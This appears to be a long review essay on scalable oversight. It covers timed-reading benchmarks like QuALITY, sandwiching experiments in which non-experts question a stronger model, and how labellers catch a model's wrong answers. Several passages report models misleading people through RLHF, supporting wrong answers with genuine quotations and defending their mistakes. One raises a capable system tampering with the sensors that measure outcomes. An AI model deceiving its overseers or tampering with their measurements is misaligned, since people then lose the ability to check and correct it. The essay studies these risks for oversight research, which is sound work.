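Giving people a capable model doesn't always raise their scores either. In a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, nearly 1,300 people assessed medical scenarios, and those using language models did no better than those relying on web searches or their own judgement. Participants often didn't know what information to give the model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: AI chatbots may give unsafe medical advice*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of hands-on laboratory work. In that trial, 5.2% of novices with models and 6.6% of those with only the web completed the main sequence of tasks, and the difference was not significant. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, but it shows that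 a large gain on written questions need not carry over to practical work.

These studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and novices would gain more accuracy by deferring to newer ones. Beam alone scores 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 61% on the pathogen test under the same exact-match rule, so a novice who copied its answers without reading the questions would score about twice as high as the experts on both.

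*SciΠvot* (2026) is one of the few comparisons between people and current models. Thirteen PhD students and postdocs, who could use an AI agent, chose the better of two research plans 73.4% of the time. Claude Opus 5, working alone, did so 38.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The test measures whether a model can recognise corrections made by human researchers, so its answer key may favour people who think like those researchers.

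## Readers with too little time on questions about long documents

Zhang and colleagues' novices had hours to work but lacked the knowledge to use the time well. Researchers can more easily create the opposite shortage by giving capable readers a story they can follow but too little time to finish it. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) did this in *QuALITY* with 381 English texts averaging 5,159 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). Most are science fiction stories, and most of the rest are articles from the magazine *Slate*.

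The team wanted a reading test for language models and needed to know which questions a skimming reader could not answer. Models at the time performed too poorly to help identify these questions, so the team used people with little time to read.

### Forty seconds with a story

The team hired 22 freelance writers, most with a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each passage in full, and each wrote ten four-option questions about it, for a total of 20 per passage. Then 45 online workers who had passed a reading test answered the questions, some with a time limit and some without.

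In the timed task, a worker could study the question and options for as long as they liked before pressing a button to reveal the passage. The passage stayed on screen for 40 seconds, and the worker then had five more seconds to choose. Five people tried each question this way. Three or five others read the whole passage without a time limit and answered all 20 questions, which took 50 to 60 minutes. They also noted whether each question had a single best answer and how much of the passage a reader would need to answer it.

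The gold label is the majority choice among the untimed readers and the question's writer. The team kept a question only if it had a majority answer and most readers found it clear, which left 6,737 of 7,620 questions. It classed 3,360 of these (49.9%) as hard because most timed readers answered each one incorrectly.

Writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each question that most timed readers missed, if most untimed readers found it clear and chose the writer's answer. Timed readers earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Untimed readers earned 50 cents whenever they matched the majority on both the answer and the question's clarity, so a misreading that most of them shared would have become the gold label. Each question in the final set cost $9.10, including the cost of discarded questions.

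### What the readers scored

To measure how well people do with unlimited time, the team had three new readers answer each of 367 questions and took the majority vote. The vote matched the gold label on 93.5% of all questions, 89.1% of hard ones and 97.0% of easy ones. Individual timed readers averaged 48.2%. After correcting for chance, the timed readers' score is 0.31, compared with 0.91 for the untimed vote.

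Comparing individuals is fairer because a vote of three people is usually more accurate than one person's answer. Individual untimed readers agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because their own votes helped set the label. The gap between individual untimed and timed readers is 43 percentage points. Both groups of QuALITY readers came from the same pool of workers, unlike GPQA's experts and non-experts, who had different training, so time probably explains nearly all of this gap.

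Even the timed readers' 48.2% may overstate what they learned from the passage. The team's best model, trained on other questions from the set, scored 43.3% when given only the questions and options. Some options evidently look more like right answers than others, and people can use those clues too.

### What "hard" means here

As with GPQA Diamond, questions are labeled hard because people got them wrong. A question counts as hard if at most two of five timed readers answered it correctly, so those readers cannot have averaged more than 40% on the hard subset, whatever the questions are like.

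The label also depends on how good the timed readers were at searching. They improved during data collection, so the same question could easily be labeled hard in one round and easy in another. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. If every question were equally difficult and each of the five readers independently had that round's average chance of answering correctly, at least three would miss a given question about 69% of the time in the first round and 35% of the time in the last.

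New readers with unlimited time disagreed with the gold label on 10.9% of questions in the hard half of the set and 3.0% in the easy half. Chance in the timed task would not explain this difference. Some hard questions are presumably subtle or arguable however long a reader spends on them.

Hard questions do not seem to require reading much more of the passage than easy ones, though. Untimed readers said that 26.1% of hard questions needed at least a third of the passage, compared with 21.7% of easy ones, and that about 19% of hard questions needed only a sentence or two. These ratings are rough, since readers often disagreed, but they suggest that many timed readers failed because they could not find the right paragraph.

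### What a hurried reader can still do

In forty seconds, a reader can search for a word and read the lines around it, as the instructions encouraged, but cannot read the whole story or connect a remark near the beginning with an event near the end. Timed readers scored 83.8% on control questions designed for quick searching, such as who speaks a particular line.

How much a text search helps these readers depends on the question. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a question about passengers trapped on an alien ship. The right option is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. According to a writer who argued for the right answer, the story never mentions bounty hunters, so searching for "bounty" would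 almost be enough to answer the question.

A question in the same group's earlier paper, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), asks what shows a space pilot's humility. One option is that he doesn't realise a fashionable bar will treat him as a celebrity, and the other is his behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. A reader can find both the bar and the watch in seconds by searching the text, but needs some sense of the character to decide which scene shows humility.

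### From 45 seconds to five minutes

Later experiments used the same stories with longer limits. The single-turn experiment allowed 90 seconds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer, and the participants used all of it. The two-turn experiment allowed five minutes, which the team set by timing people in a pilot. Bowman and colleagues also chose five minutes, to stop participants from reading the whole story.

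The table compares each limit with the 15 to 30 minutes that a full reading takes.

| Experiment | Time with the passage | Share of a full reading | Options | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 40 seconds, plus 5 to answer | 2–4% | 4 | None |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds | 5–10% | 2 | None, or excerpts with or without arguments |
| Wen and colleagues | 3 minutes | 10–20% | 2 | A model's answer and argument |
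| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 5 minutes | 17–33% | 2 | Excerpts, with or without arguments |
| Bowman and colleagues | 5 minutes | 17–33% | 4 | None, or an AI assistant |

A few extra minutes seem to have helped readers working alone very little. Bowman and colleagues' participants averaged 48.6% without the assistant, almost exactly what Pang and colleagues' workers scored in 45 seconds. In pilots for the single-turn experiment, it made almost no difference whether the limit was 60, 90 or 120 seconds. In the main experiment, people with 90 seconds and only the passage scored between 62.5% and 70.2%, depending on how the team had picked the wrong option. Corrected for chance with two options, those scores become 0.25 to 0.40, a range that includes the 45-second readers' 0.31.

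All of these comparisons are imperfect. Pang and colleagues' workers had plenty of practice and a bonus for each right answer, while Bowman and colleagues' participants had no direct incentive to be right. Bowman and colleagues also left out a fifth participant, apparently a gifted speed-reader, who scored 89% working alone and would have raised the average to about 57%. Still, extra time might plausibly help in jumps rather than steadily, because someone who has searched for the obvious words may have little left to try short of reading the story.

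Zhang and colleagues' novices also gained little from extra time when they had only the web, but QuALITY readers were much closer to being able to answer correctly. A QuALITY reader needs under an hour to go from about 50% to about 90% accuracy and can answer 20 questions in that hour. That is three minutes per question, less than the five-minute experiments allowed. Time is short only because each new question comes with a new story, so a labeller with many questions about one document should read the whole document.

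### Why researchers use reading questions

The main attraction of questions about long documents is that their gold labels are cheap and fairly reliable. Anyone who reads well can check one, so researchers don't have to find three chemists with the right speciality. By contrast, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about subjects most of them knew little about, such as exascale computing and mirror life. The team wrote the claims from sources such as NASA's published material, but no domain experts verified them.

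Some of QuALITY's labels are also questionable. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used only hard questions on which every untimed reader had agreed with the gold label. People who then read the stories to argue about them rated 10% of the answers as arguable and another 3% as probably or definitely wrong. The team estimated that even an ideal judge would score about 92.5%.

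The design also lets the experimenter control how much a reader knows. The stories are fiction, so general knowledge rarely reveals the answer, and a reader who has never seen a particular story from the 1950s starts with almost no information about it. The experimenter can then provide anything from five minutes with the full text to only the passages that debaters quote, as Michael and colleagues did with their judges.

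### Where the comparison with superhuman models breaks down

Limiting readers' time is a weak substitute for using readers who lack knowledge, because a quotation can be enough for a hurried reader to answer the question. Anyone who reads the line in which the alien ship mentions its masters has what they need, but a reader who lacks a concept can't learn it from a quotation in three minutes.

Michael and colleagues dropped questions that untimed readers said needed only a sentence or two of the text, because a single quotation might have settled them. In the single-turn experiment, which used less carefully chosen questions, short excerpts selected by people arguing for each option raised accuracy by only about four to ten points, to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Genuine quotations can also mislead. Wen and colleagues describe models that supported wrong answers with fragments of the story, which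 caused trouble even for people who checked them against the text.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that reading experiments limit the judge artificially. They expect superhuman models to differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and argue that experiments should reproduce several of these gaps. In their own experiments, which used weaker language models as judges, debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. It helped little or not at all on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. A method that works for someone who hasn't read the document may therefore do little for someone who cannot follow the reasoning.

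Carro and colleagues describe QuALITY's reading task as not particularly complex, but they accept that every way of creating the gap has limits, including theirs. They measured their participants' ignorance directly by asking them to choose between two answers before any debate. Participants were right about half the time, as they would have been by guessing.

Real supervisors still often have too little time, especially where the people qualified to judge are expensive. For *JudgmentBench*, a collection of expert judgements on AI-written legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) valued the time of lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour. At that rate, the $9.10 that paid for one QuALITY question would buy about 33 seconds of a lawyer's time. One of the legal tasks is to report every gap and contradiction in a set of trial documents. To check such a report properly, a labeller would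 need legal training and enough time to read the documents.

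## Non-experts questioning a stronger model in sandwiching experiments

A capable person given five minutes with a story, or half an hour with a search engine, still falls well short of expert accuracy. A sandwiching experiment measures how much of that gap the person can close by questioning a model that knows more than they do but often makes mistakes. The name comes from the model's ability, which is between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who score the result.

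### Cotra's proposal

The idea of sandwiching comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). Cotra's main example was GPT-3, which had been trained on a lot of text about illness, probably enough to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But GPT-3 tended to continue a conversation as a random internet user might, so its advice was worse than it could have been. Cotra wanted to know how people who understand less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

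This problem does not arise for every task. A program can learn to play Go better than any person by training on wins and losses, which a computer can count without human judgement. Cotra was interested in tasks like giving advice or summarising research, where people have to supply the training signal.

Supervision of a model that knows more than everybody is hard to study because nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using tasks on which some people know more than the model, and keeping those people away from the non-experts' work. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers train a model to write short programs, and people who can't code then try to match its performance by training a model in some other way. In another, the non-experts speak only one of the two languages in a translation task and have at most a dictionary for the other.

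Cotra guessed that the non-experts would need a lot of help. Models might explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, and a large problem might have to be split among many people. Cotra also warned that the models of 2021 might not be good enough to provide such help.

### Three parties and two loops

Bowman and colleagues made the proposal into a more precise procedure with three parties. The experts can judge the model's work and honestly try to. The model has most of the skill the task requires but does not reliably use it. The non-experts understand the task and want the model to do it well, but cannot do it or check the result without help.

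In what the team calls the inner loop, the non-experts try repeatedly to get reliable work out of the model. They may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. They stop once they are convinced they have succeeded, and the experts then compare the model's behaviour with that of a model they have supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and run the inner loop again, until they can say how often this kind of method fails and how much harm its failures would do.

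In the health example, the non-experts would have no medical training and could not consult a doctor or the medical literature. They might ask the model the same question in many ways and accept only advice that it gives consistently and for sensible-sounding reasons. Doctors would review the advice only after the non-experts said they were satisfied. If the doctors found some of it dangerous, the researchers would learn that consistency is not enough to show that advice is safe, without any patient having followed it.

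The long-term aim is for non-experts to succeed at the first attempt, on many different tasks, without relying on experts to check their answers. Experts could not provide that check if the model surpassed all of them. The decision to stop questioning the model is therefore an important part of the test. Non-experts who reach 90% accuracy but believe they have reached 99% have not learned to supervise the model, even if 90% is a large improvement.

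### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version in 2022. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful.

The team used two sets of four-option questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Participants had no time limit on these questions but could not search the web. QuALITY consists of questions about long stories, and participants had five minutes for each question. The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task and paid them at least $20 an hour. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Because the unassisted questions came second, any skill gained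 through practice would have raised the unassisted scores, so practice can't explain the benefit of the assistant.

The assistant did not automatically see the question, so participants had to decide what to ask. On QuALITY, it had the story from the start. Participants could reset the conversation, which cleared the assistant's memory but left the earlier text on the screen. Resetting helped because the assistant tended to defend its mistakes rather than contradict itself. Participants finally chose an option and one of five confidence levels, from 25% for a guess to 100%.

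| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts | 90.0% (estimate) | 93.5% |

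For the stronger of the two assistant scores, the assistant wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered using the version a reward model rated highest. On MMLU, it was also given five questions with their correct answers, which would count as expert help in a strict sandwiching experiment.

With the assistant, participants scored about ten points above the assistant's best result on both tasks. They beat their own unassisted average by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, closing 55% and 63% of the gap to the experts, respectively. But the MMLU expert score is only the benchmark creators' guess at what a committee of specialists would achieve, and the QuALITY expert score comes from a vote of three readers with unlimited time.

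With a sample of 100 questions, the random choice of questions can easily shift a score by four or five points. The gains over unassisted work are too large to be explained this way. The ten-point lead over the assistant is less certain, especially because the assistant was scored on the full question sets and the participants only on samples.

### Missing participants, revealed answers and confidence

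All of these results leave out one of the five people on each task. The one on MMLU, who seemed to have a talent for trivia, scored 84% without the assistant. Including this person would have raised the unassisted average from 57.2% to about 62.6%. The exclusions follow from the design, since someone who outscores the model cannot serve as the non-expert in a sandwiching experiment, but a developer hiring labellers would want to keep both people. As Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, excluding them also makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant doesn't help.

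Showing participants the correct answer after every question was a more serious departure from the original proposal. It let them learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked, whereas someone supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer wouldn't get that feedback. Their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so the feedback may not have taught them much. But comparing halves would miss anything they learned in the first few questions, such as how far to trust the assistant in general.

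Having the assistant made participants more confident on both tasks, but their confidence became a better match for their accuracy only on QuALITY. There, average confidence rose from 38% to 75% and accuracy from 48.6% to 76.8%, so participants went from badly underrating themselves to being about right. On MMLU, confidence rose from 54% to 80%, overtaking accuracy. Calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy across the five confidence levels, fell from 17 to 7 points on QuALITY and rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU. One plausible reason is that QuALITY participants could look for the assistant's evidence in the story, while MMLU participants often had to rely only on what the assistant said.

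The errors were also hard to filter out by confidence. When the team combined the four assisted participants' answers, 84 of the combined MMLU answers had the maximum confidence of 99%, and 81% of those were right. Keeping only the maximum-confidence answers would still have left about 16 of the 22 errors on MMLU and about 11 of the 14 on QuALITY.

One MMLU question asked which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and colleagues. The participant sensibly asked the assistant about two of the options as separate true-or-false questions, resetting the conversation between them. The assistant rejected authoritarian leadership, which was the correct answer. It also contradicted itself, ranking authoritarian leaders in the middle in one conversation and last in the next. The contradiction could have warned the participant that the assistant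 was unreliable on this question, but both rankings counted against the correct option, and the participant chose democratic leadership.

Bowman and colleagues do not think that simply chatting with a model will be enough to supervise more capable ones. They point out that a model can make confident errors like this one, and that its answers may leave out information it has learned. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the assistant had in effect already received some training on the task. The most important supervision will probably involve tasks much less familiar to the model.

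### When voting helps

To get more out of weak labellers, the team combined the answers of four participants. It multiplied the probabilities they gave each option, then chose the option with the highest product. A participant who picked option B with 60% confidence was counted as giving about 13% to each of the other three. Someone with 25% confidence gave every option the same probability and so had no influence on the result.

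Voting raised the accuracy of people working alone by 8.8 points on MMLU but only 1.4 on QuALITY, probably because MMLU participants knew different things, whereas no QuALITY participant had read the story. On an MMLU question about contracts, one person may know some law while the other three admit to guessing, so the weighted vote follows the one who knows. On QuALITY, four people who search the story for the same words from the question will find the same paragraphs and miss the same others. Their confidence also averaged 38%, so weighting votes by confidence does little to identify the right answer.

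Even on MMLU, the vote fell far short of what four people with unrelated knowledge could achieve. An accuracy of 57.2%, corrected for chance, corresponds to knowing about 43% of the answers. If what each person knew were independent of what the others knew, at least one of the four would know the answer to 89% of the questions. Always choosing that person's answer, and guessing when nobody knew, would score about 92%. The actual vote scored 66.0%, so the participants must have known many of the same things, or been confident in enough wrong answers to outvote the person who knew. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 83%, but the actual vote scored 50.0%.

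With the assistant, voting helped more on QuALITY (9.2 points) than on MMLU (2.6 points). This may be because the MMLU participants were all relying on one model's memory. A model that has a fact wrong will often give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and voting can't remove an error that all the voters share. QuALITY participants also used the same model, but each had time to ask it only a few questions and probably saw different parts of the story. One person who had found the decisive passage could then outweigh three with vaguer impressions. This explanation is tentative because the differences amount to only a handful of questions per task.

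### Knowing the answer or deferring to the model

A person could do well on MMLU without being good at questioning the assistant, by answering the questions they know and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that this strategy may explain some of the gain. They analysed the transcripts from the 2022 experiment and from an otherwise similar one that Bowman's team ran with a stronger model.

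On MMLU, participants were less accurate in longer conversations. In the original experiment, they sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. At that rate, five more messages would correspond to a drop in accuracy from 75% to about 68%. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. With the stronger model, the averages were further apart, at 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no significant relationship between conversation length and accuracy with either model.

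The pattern on MMLU is consistent with participants deferring to the assistant on questions they couldn't answer, since people have little reason to ask about answers they know. It is also consistent with skilled cross-examination, because hard questions would still produce long conversations and low accuracy. Participants also usually sent several messages, whereas deferring takes only one, containing the question and its options.

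The transcripts that Bowman and colleagues published include both approaches. In one, the question concerned a deed that limited how buyers could divide farmland. The participant had the assistant define three of the four legal terms in the answer choices, then asked which of those would cover a restriction on lot size. In another, about the sociologist Max Weber, the participant finished by pasting in the whole question and choosing the option the assistant recommended. Both answers were correct, so the scores alone don't show which approach was used.

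The published accuracies can show how far the strategy would get by itself. Let k be a person's chance-corrected accuracy without help, which is the share of answers they know if they guess blindly on the rest, and let a be the assistant's accuracy when asked directly. Someone who answers the questions they know and defers on the others will have an accuracy of

k + (1 − k) × a

On MMLU, k is 0.429, so the predicted accuracy is 0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572, or 75.6%. Participants scored 75.4%. On QuALITY, k is 0.315, so the predicted accuracy is 0.315 + 0.685 × 0.592, or 72.0%, but participants scored 76.8%.

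| | Known without help | Assistant's accuracy | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.9% | 57.2% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| QuALITY | 31.5% | 59.2% | 72.0% | 76.8% |

The strategy is therefore enough to produce the whole MMLU result. This does not prove participants followed it, and the almost perfect match is partly luck, because the assisted and unassisted scores come from different samples of 100 questions.

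The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that the assistant is as accurate on the questions a person doesn't know as on the ones they do. It is probably less accurate on the unknown questions, because a fact that is obscure to people is likely to be rare in the text a model learns from. If the assistant got 70% of the known MMLU questions right, it would have to get about 48% of the others right to average 57.2% overall, and the predicted score would fall to 70.1%. Participants would then have gained about five points in some other way, perhaps by questioning the assistant well.

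A more accurate assistant would change the result in the other direction. If participants could have deferred to the best of 20 chains of reasoning, they would have scored 80.4% on MMLU and 77.3% on QuALITY, which is higher than their actual score on MMLU and about the same as their score on QuALITY. They had no tool for picking the best of 20, but several found that the assistant gave better answers when they asked it to work through a problem in steps.

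The extra 4.8 points on QuALITY may reflect real checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, argue that participants could not have relied on their own knowledge because they had no time to read the story. They could, however, ask for evidence and look it up. One participant's most reliable method was to ask for a quotation that contained the answer and then check it. When the assistant paraphrased, it often mentioned something distinctive, such as a radium gun, that participants could search for.

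Participants could also notice when a reply didn't fit the question. One question was about Dennis, a space patrol captain, and in one wrong option a Martian mugs him. When the participant asked whether anyone ever mugs Dennis, the assistant said yes, but described a battle with a space pirate. The participant still chose the right option. This kind of checking worked less well on questions of interpretation, where participants found that the assistant made things up more often. The surplus of 4.8 points is also small enough to be due to chance.

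Under the independence assumption, someone who followed the strategy would still catch 43% of the assistant's errors on MMLU, because they know the answers to 43% of the questions. But they could have found all of these errors without talking to the assistant. GPQA's non-experts had a chance-corrected score of 0.12, so with the same strategy they would catch only about 12% of a model's errors.

Even this catch rate would probably fall as models improved, because more of the remaining errors would be on questions that few people can answer. Once a model can correctly answer every question its supervisor can, the supervisor catches no errors this way, however high the supervisor's score. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether an oversight method does better than deferring to the model, and whether it keeps working as models become more capable and problems get harder.

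### When the model passes the experts

In 2022, the assistant's best scores were in the sixties and the experts' were around 90%, so the model was well below the experts, as sandwiching requires. On GPQA Diamond, the best models now score around 95%, while people with PhDs in the relevant subjects scored just under 70%. Chandra and colleagues believe that some models may also already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations in parts of theoretical physics. In a sandwiching experiment, a specialist relying on one of the solutions that later proved wrong would have marked the non-experts down for accepting a correct answer.

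An experiment does not need experts who outscore the model if it has a reliable answer key and the model still makes mistakes. Anyone with an hour can check the answer to a reading question against the story, however capable the model is. But more capable models make fewer mistakes to study. A model that is right 95% of the time makes about ten errors on the 198 Diamond questions, and reviewers have disputed the labels of seven of the 198. To observe 100 errors at that accuracy, an experimenter would need about 2,000 questions, with labels much more reliable than Diamond's.

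One solution is to use a weaker model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, solved 54% of Chandra and colleagues' physics problems with web access, so specialists could still score its work on many of them. This lets researchers compare methods, but success with a weak model may not carry over to a strong one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports tests of oversight methods in four games, one of which involved code with hidden backdoors. Every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

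Cotra was more hopeful that methods would carry over. If a method works in several fields, for people at several levels of ability, without drawing on any expert's knowledge, Cotra saw no particular reason for it to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. That seems right for methods that work because people can check evidence for themselves. It is wrong for the strategy of answering when you know the answer and deferring to the model otherwise, which does well as long as people know things that the model doesn't. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to test the same method on a series of increasingly capable models and see whether the catch rate falls.

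For models that outperform all humans at a task, Cotra suggested giving both experts and non-experts the best available assistance. For example, if a model could pick stocks better than the best hedge fund analysts, one could compare a version trained by assisted analysts with one trained by assisted members of the public. If the analysts' version were better, the assistance would not have made up for the public's lack of expertise. Similar performance would be encouraging, though both groups might have learned the same mistake from the same assistant.

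Researchers can also check some answers by waiting, since a year later anyone can see which stocks went up. Cotra thought this was a reasonable way to test methods but frightening to depend on in the long run, because a sufficiently capable system could interfere with the cameras and sensors people use to measure outcomes.

Another approach builds the upper layer from people who each know a small part of the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the observation that a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. In the paper's method, each option on a multiple-choice question belongs to a different specialist. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether that person's option is correct.

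If the answer is no, the researchers know one wrong option and can check whether the model chose it. With four options, a model that gets a question wrong will choose the ruled-out option a third of the time on average. So if the model does this on 10% of such questions, it must be wrong on about 30% and right on about 70%. In general, if K is the number of options and q the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out one, its estimated accuracy is

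(K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Partial answers carry less information than full ones, so in this example the researchers would need nearly four times as many for an equally precise estimate. The method can measure a model's accuracy even if no single person could answer the questions. But it depends on each specialist being right about their own option, so it would not help with a model that knows more cardiology than the cardiologist.

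Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, avoid the need for a superior expert by judging the result against what the user wants. Their non-expert wants a website but can't write a professional specification for it. The model breaks the job into small decisions and asks the user to select or rank options, and the user can also reply that they don't know or don't care. In the main tests, one language model simulated the user, with access to a hidden description of the desired site, and another checked how many of that description's requirements the finished specification met.

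When GPT-5 wrote the specification, this process met 67.0% of the requirements, compared with 50.3% for an ordinary conversation. This kind of answer key stays valid as models improve, because people remain the authority on what they want. But the score mostly measures how well a model discovers what someone wants, and it is weak evidence of whether that person would notice a false statement about chemistry or a security flaw in the finished website.

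Experts may keep their lead longer in work that has no answer key. Chandra and colleagues think that physics still needs human experts to construct theories and ask the right questions, even if models can do the calculations. Bowman and colleagues used stored labels, but a sandwiching experiment on such work could not. Experts would have to judge what the non-experts and the model produced, and they might well disagree.

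## Checking an answer that a stronger model has already given

In the sandwiching experiments, people had to find the right answer with a model's help. A labeller who only has to approve or reject a finished answer may do better or worse than exam scores like those on GPQA suggest.

### Reasons to expect checking to be easier

Some tasks take far more work to solve than to check. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of finding a video game that fits a set of clues. The search may be long, but once a model names a game, anyone can look up its release year and the other details. The paper reports that most such research tasks are easier to check than to solve, and that the difference grows as the tasks get harder.

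*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this kind of advantage from the one people have with plain facts, where they recognise a name more easily than they recall it. Recognition is little help to someone who never knew the fact. A multiple-choice exam already allows recognition, since the right answer is on the page, and GPQA's non-experts scored 34% with that advantage. A model's answer adds an explanation, which a labeller can test one step at a time.

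*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence from mathematics, although its checkers were language models. Three models wrote solutions to very hard problems, human annotators marked every step, and each model then judged its own steps. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a model that approved all of its own steps would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly, making the two shares equal. A higher share for checking means only that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

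### Reasons to expect a wrong answer to get through

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, argues that checking an answer is easier than solving the problem only if there is a limited procedure for deciding whether the answer is correct. Unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments have no such procedure, so the checker needs the same competence as the solver. A student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but can't use it may also be unable to judge a proof that relies on it.

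People can also miss errors in work they have the skills to check, because nothing prompts them to look closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. Participants who missed these hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

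These arguments apply to different tasks, and a labeller probably does some of each. The useful measurement is therefore how many wrong answers people catch, which ordinary accuracy figures do not always show.

### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a labeller approves 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verdicts would be:

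| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All answers | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The labeller gives the correct verdict on 895 answers, an accuracy of 89.5%. Approving every answer unread would score 90%, so by this measure the labeller is worse than no labeller. But only 60 of the 915 approved answers (6.6%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all the model's answers. The labeller has removed two fifths of the wrong answers but also rejected 45 correct ones.

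Overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and this model gives nine right answers for every wrong one. The labeller can therefore score higher than they would by approving every answer only if the percentage of wrong answers they catch is more than nine times the percentage of right answers they reject. Here they catch 40% and reject 5%, a ratio of eight. If the model were right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to be more than 99. The same labeller would then score 94.5%, compared with 99% for approving everything, even though their checking would reduce the share of wrong answers among those approved from 1% to about 0.6%.

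More generally, let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of right answers the labeller approves, and f the false positive rate. The odds that an approved answer is wrong are

((1 − a) / a) × (f / t)

In the example, this is 1/9 × 0.60/0.95, or about 0.07. The ratio f/t measures how informative the approvals are, whatever the model's accuracy. If the ratio is 1, the developer learns nothing from an approval.

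The rejections in this example are less reliable than the approvals. More than half of the rejected answers are correct, so a developer who used them as examples of bad answers would mostly be penalising correct ones.

A person who is poor at answering questions can still give useful approvals. A non-expert might choose an option before seeing the model's, then approve the model's answer only if the two match. If they are right 34% of the time, like GPQA's non-experts, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, they will approve 34% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. The ratio f/t is then 0.65, close to the 0.63 in the example above. If the model is right 90% of the time, 6.7% of the approved answers would be wrong.

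However, this person also rejects two thirds of the right answers. The calculation also assumes that people and the model choose different wrong options. If the same wrong option tempts both, a match is weaker evidence that the answer is right, and could even be evidence that it is wrong. Still, a low exam score doesn't mean someone's checking is worthless, provided they reach their own answer independently, but labellers usually see the model's answer first.

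### Law, medicine and an invented language

Recchia and colleagues, whose reanalysis of the 2022 sandwiching transcripts suggested that people deferred to the model, also ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew that it was usually right but sometimes wrong.

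In one experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions alone and then discussed them with GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by adopting the model's direct answers.

Each participant had exactly one question that the model got wrong when asked directly. By the team's count, participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of these 192 questions, a catch rate of 37.5%. To reach 71% overall, they must have kept about 82% of the model's right answers. When a participant and the model agreed, the answer was wrong about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for the model alone. Like the labeller in the worked example, participants lowered the overall accuracy, but their agreement with the model was some evidence that its answer was right.

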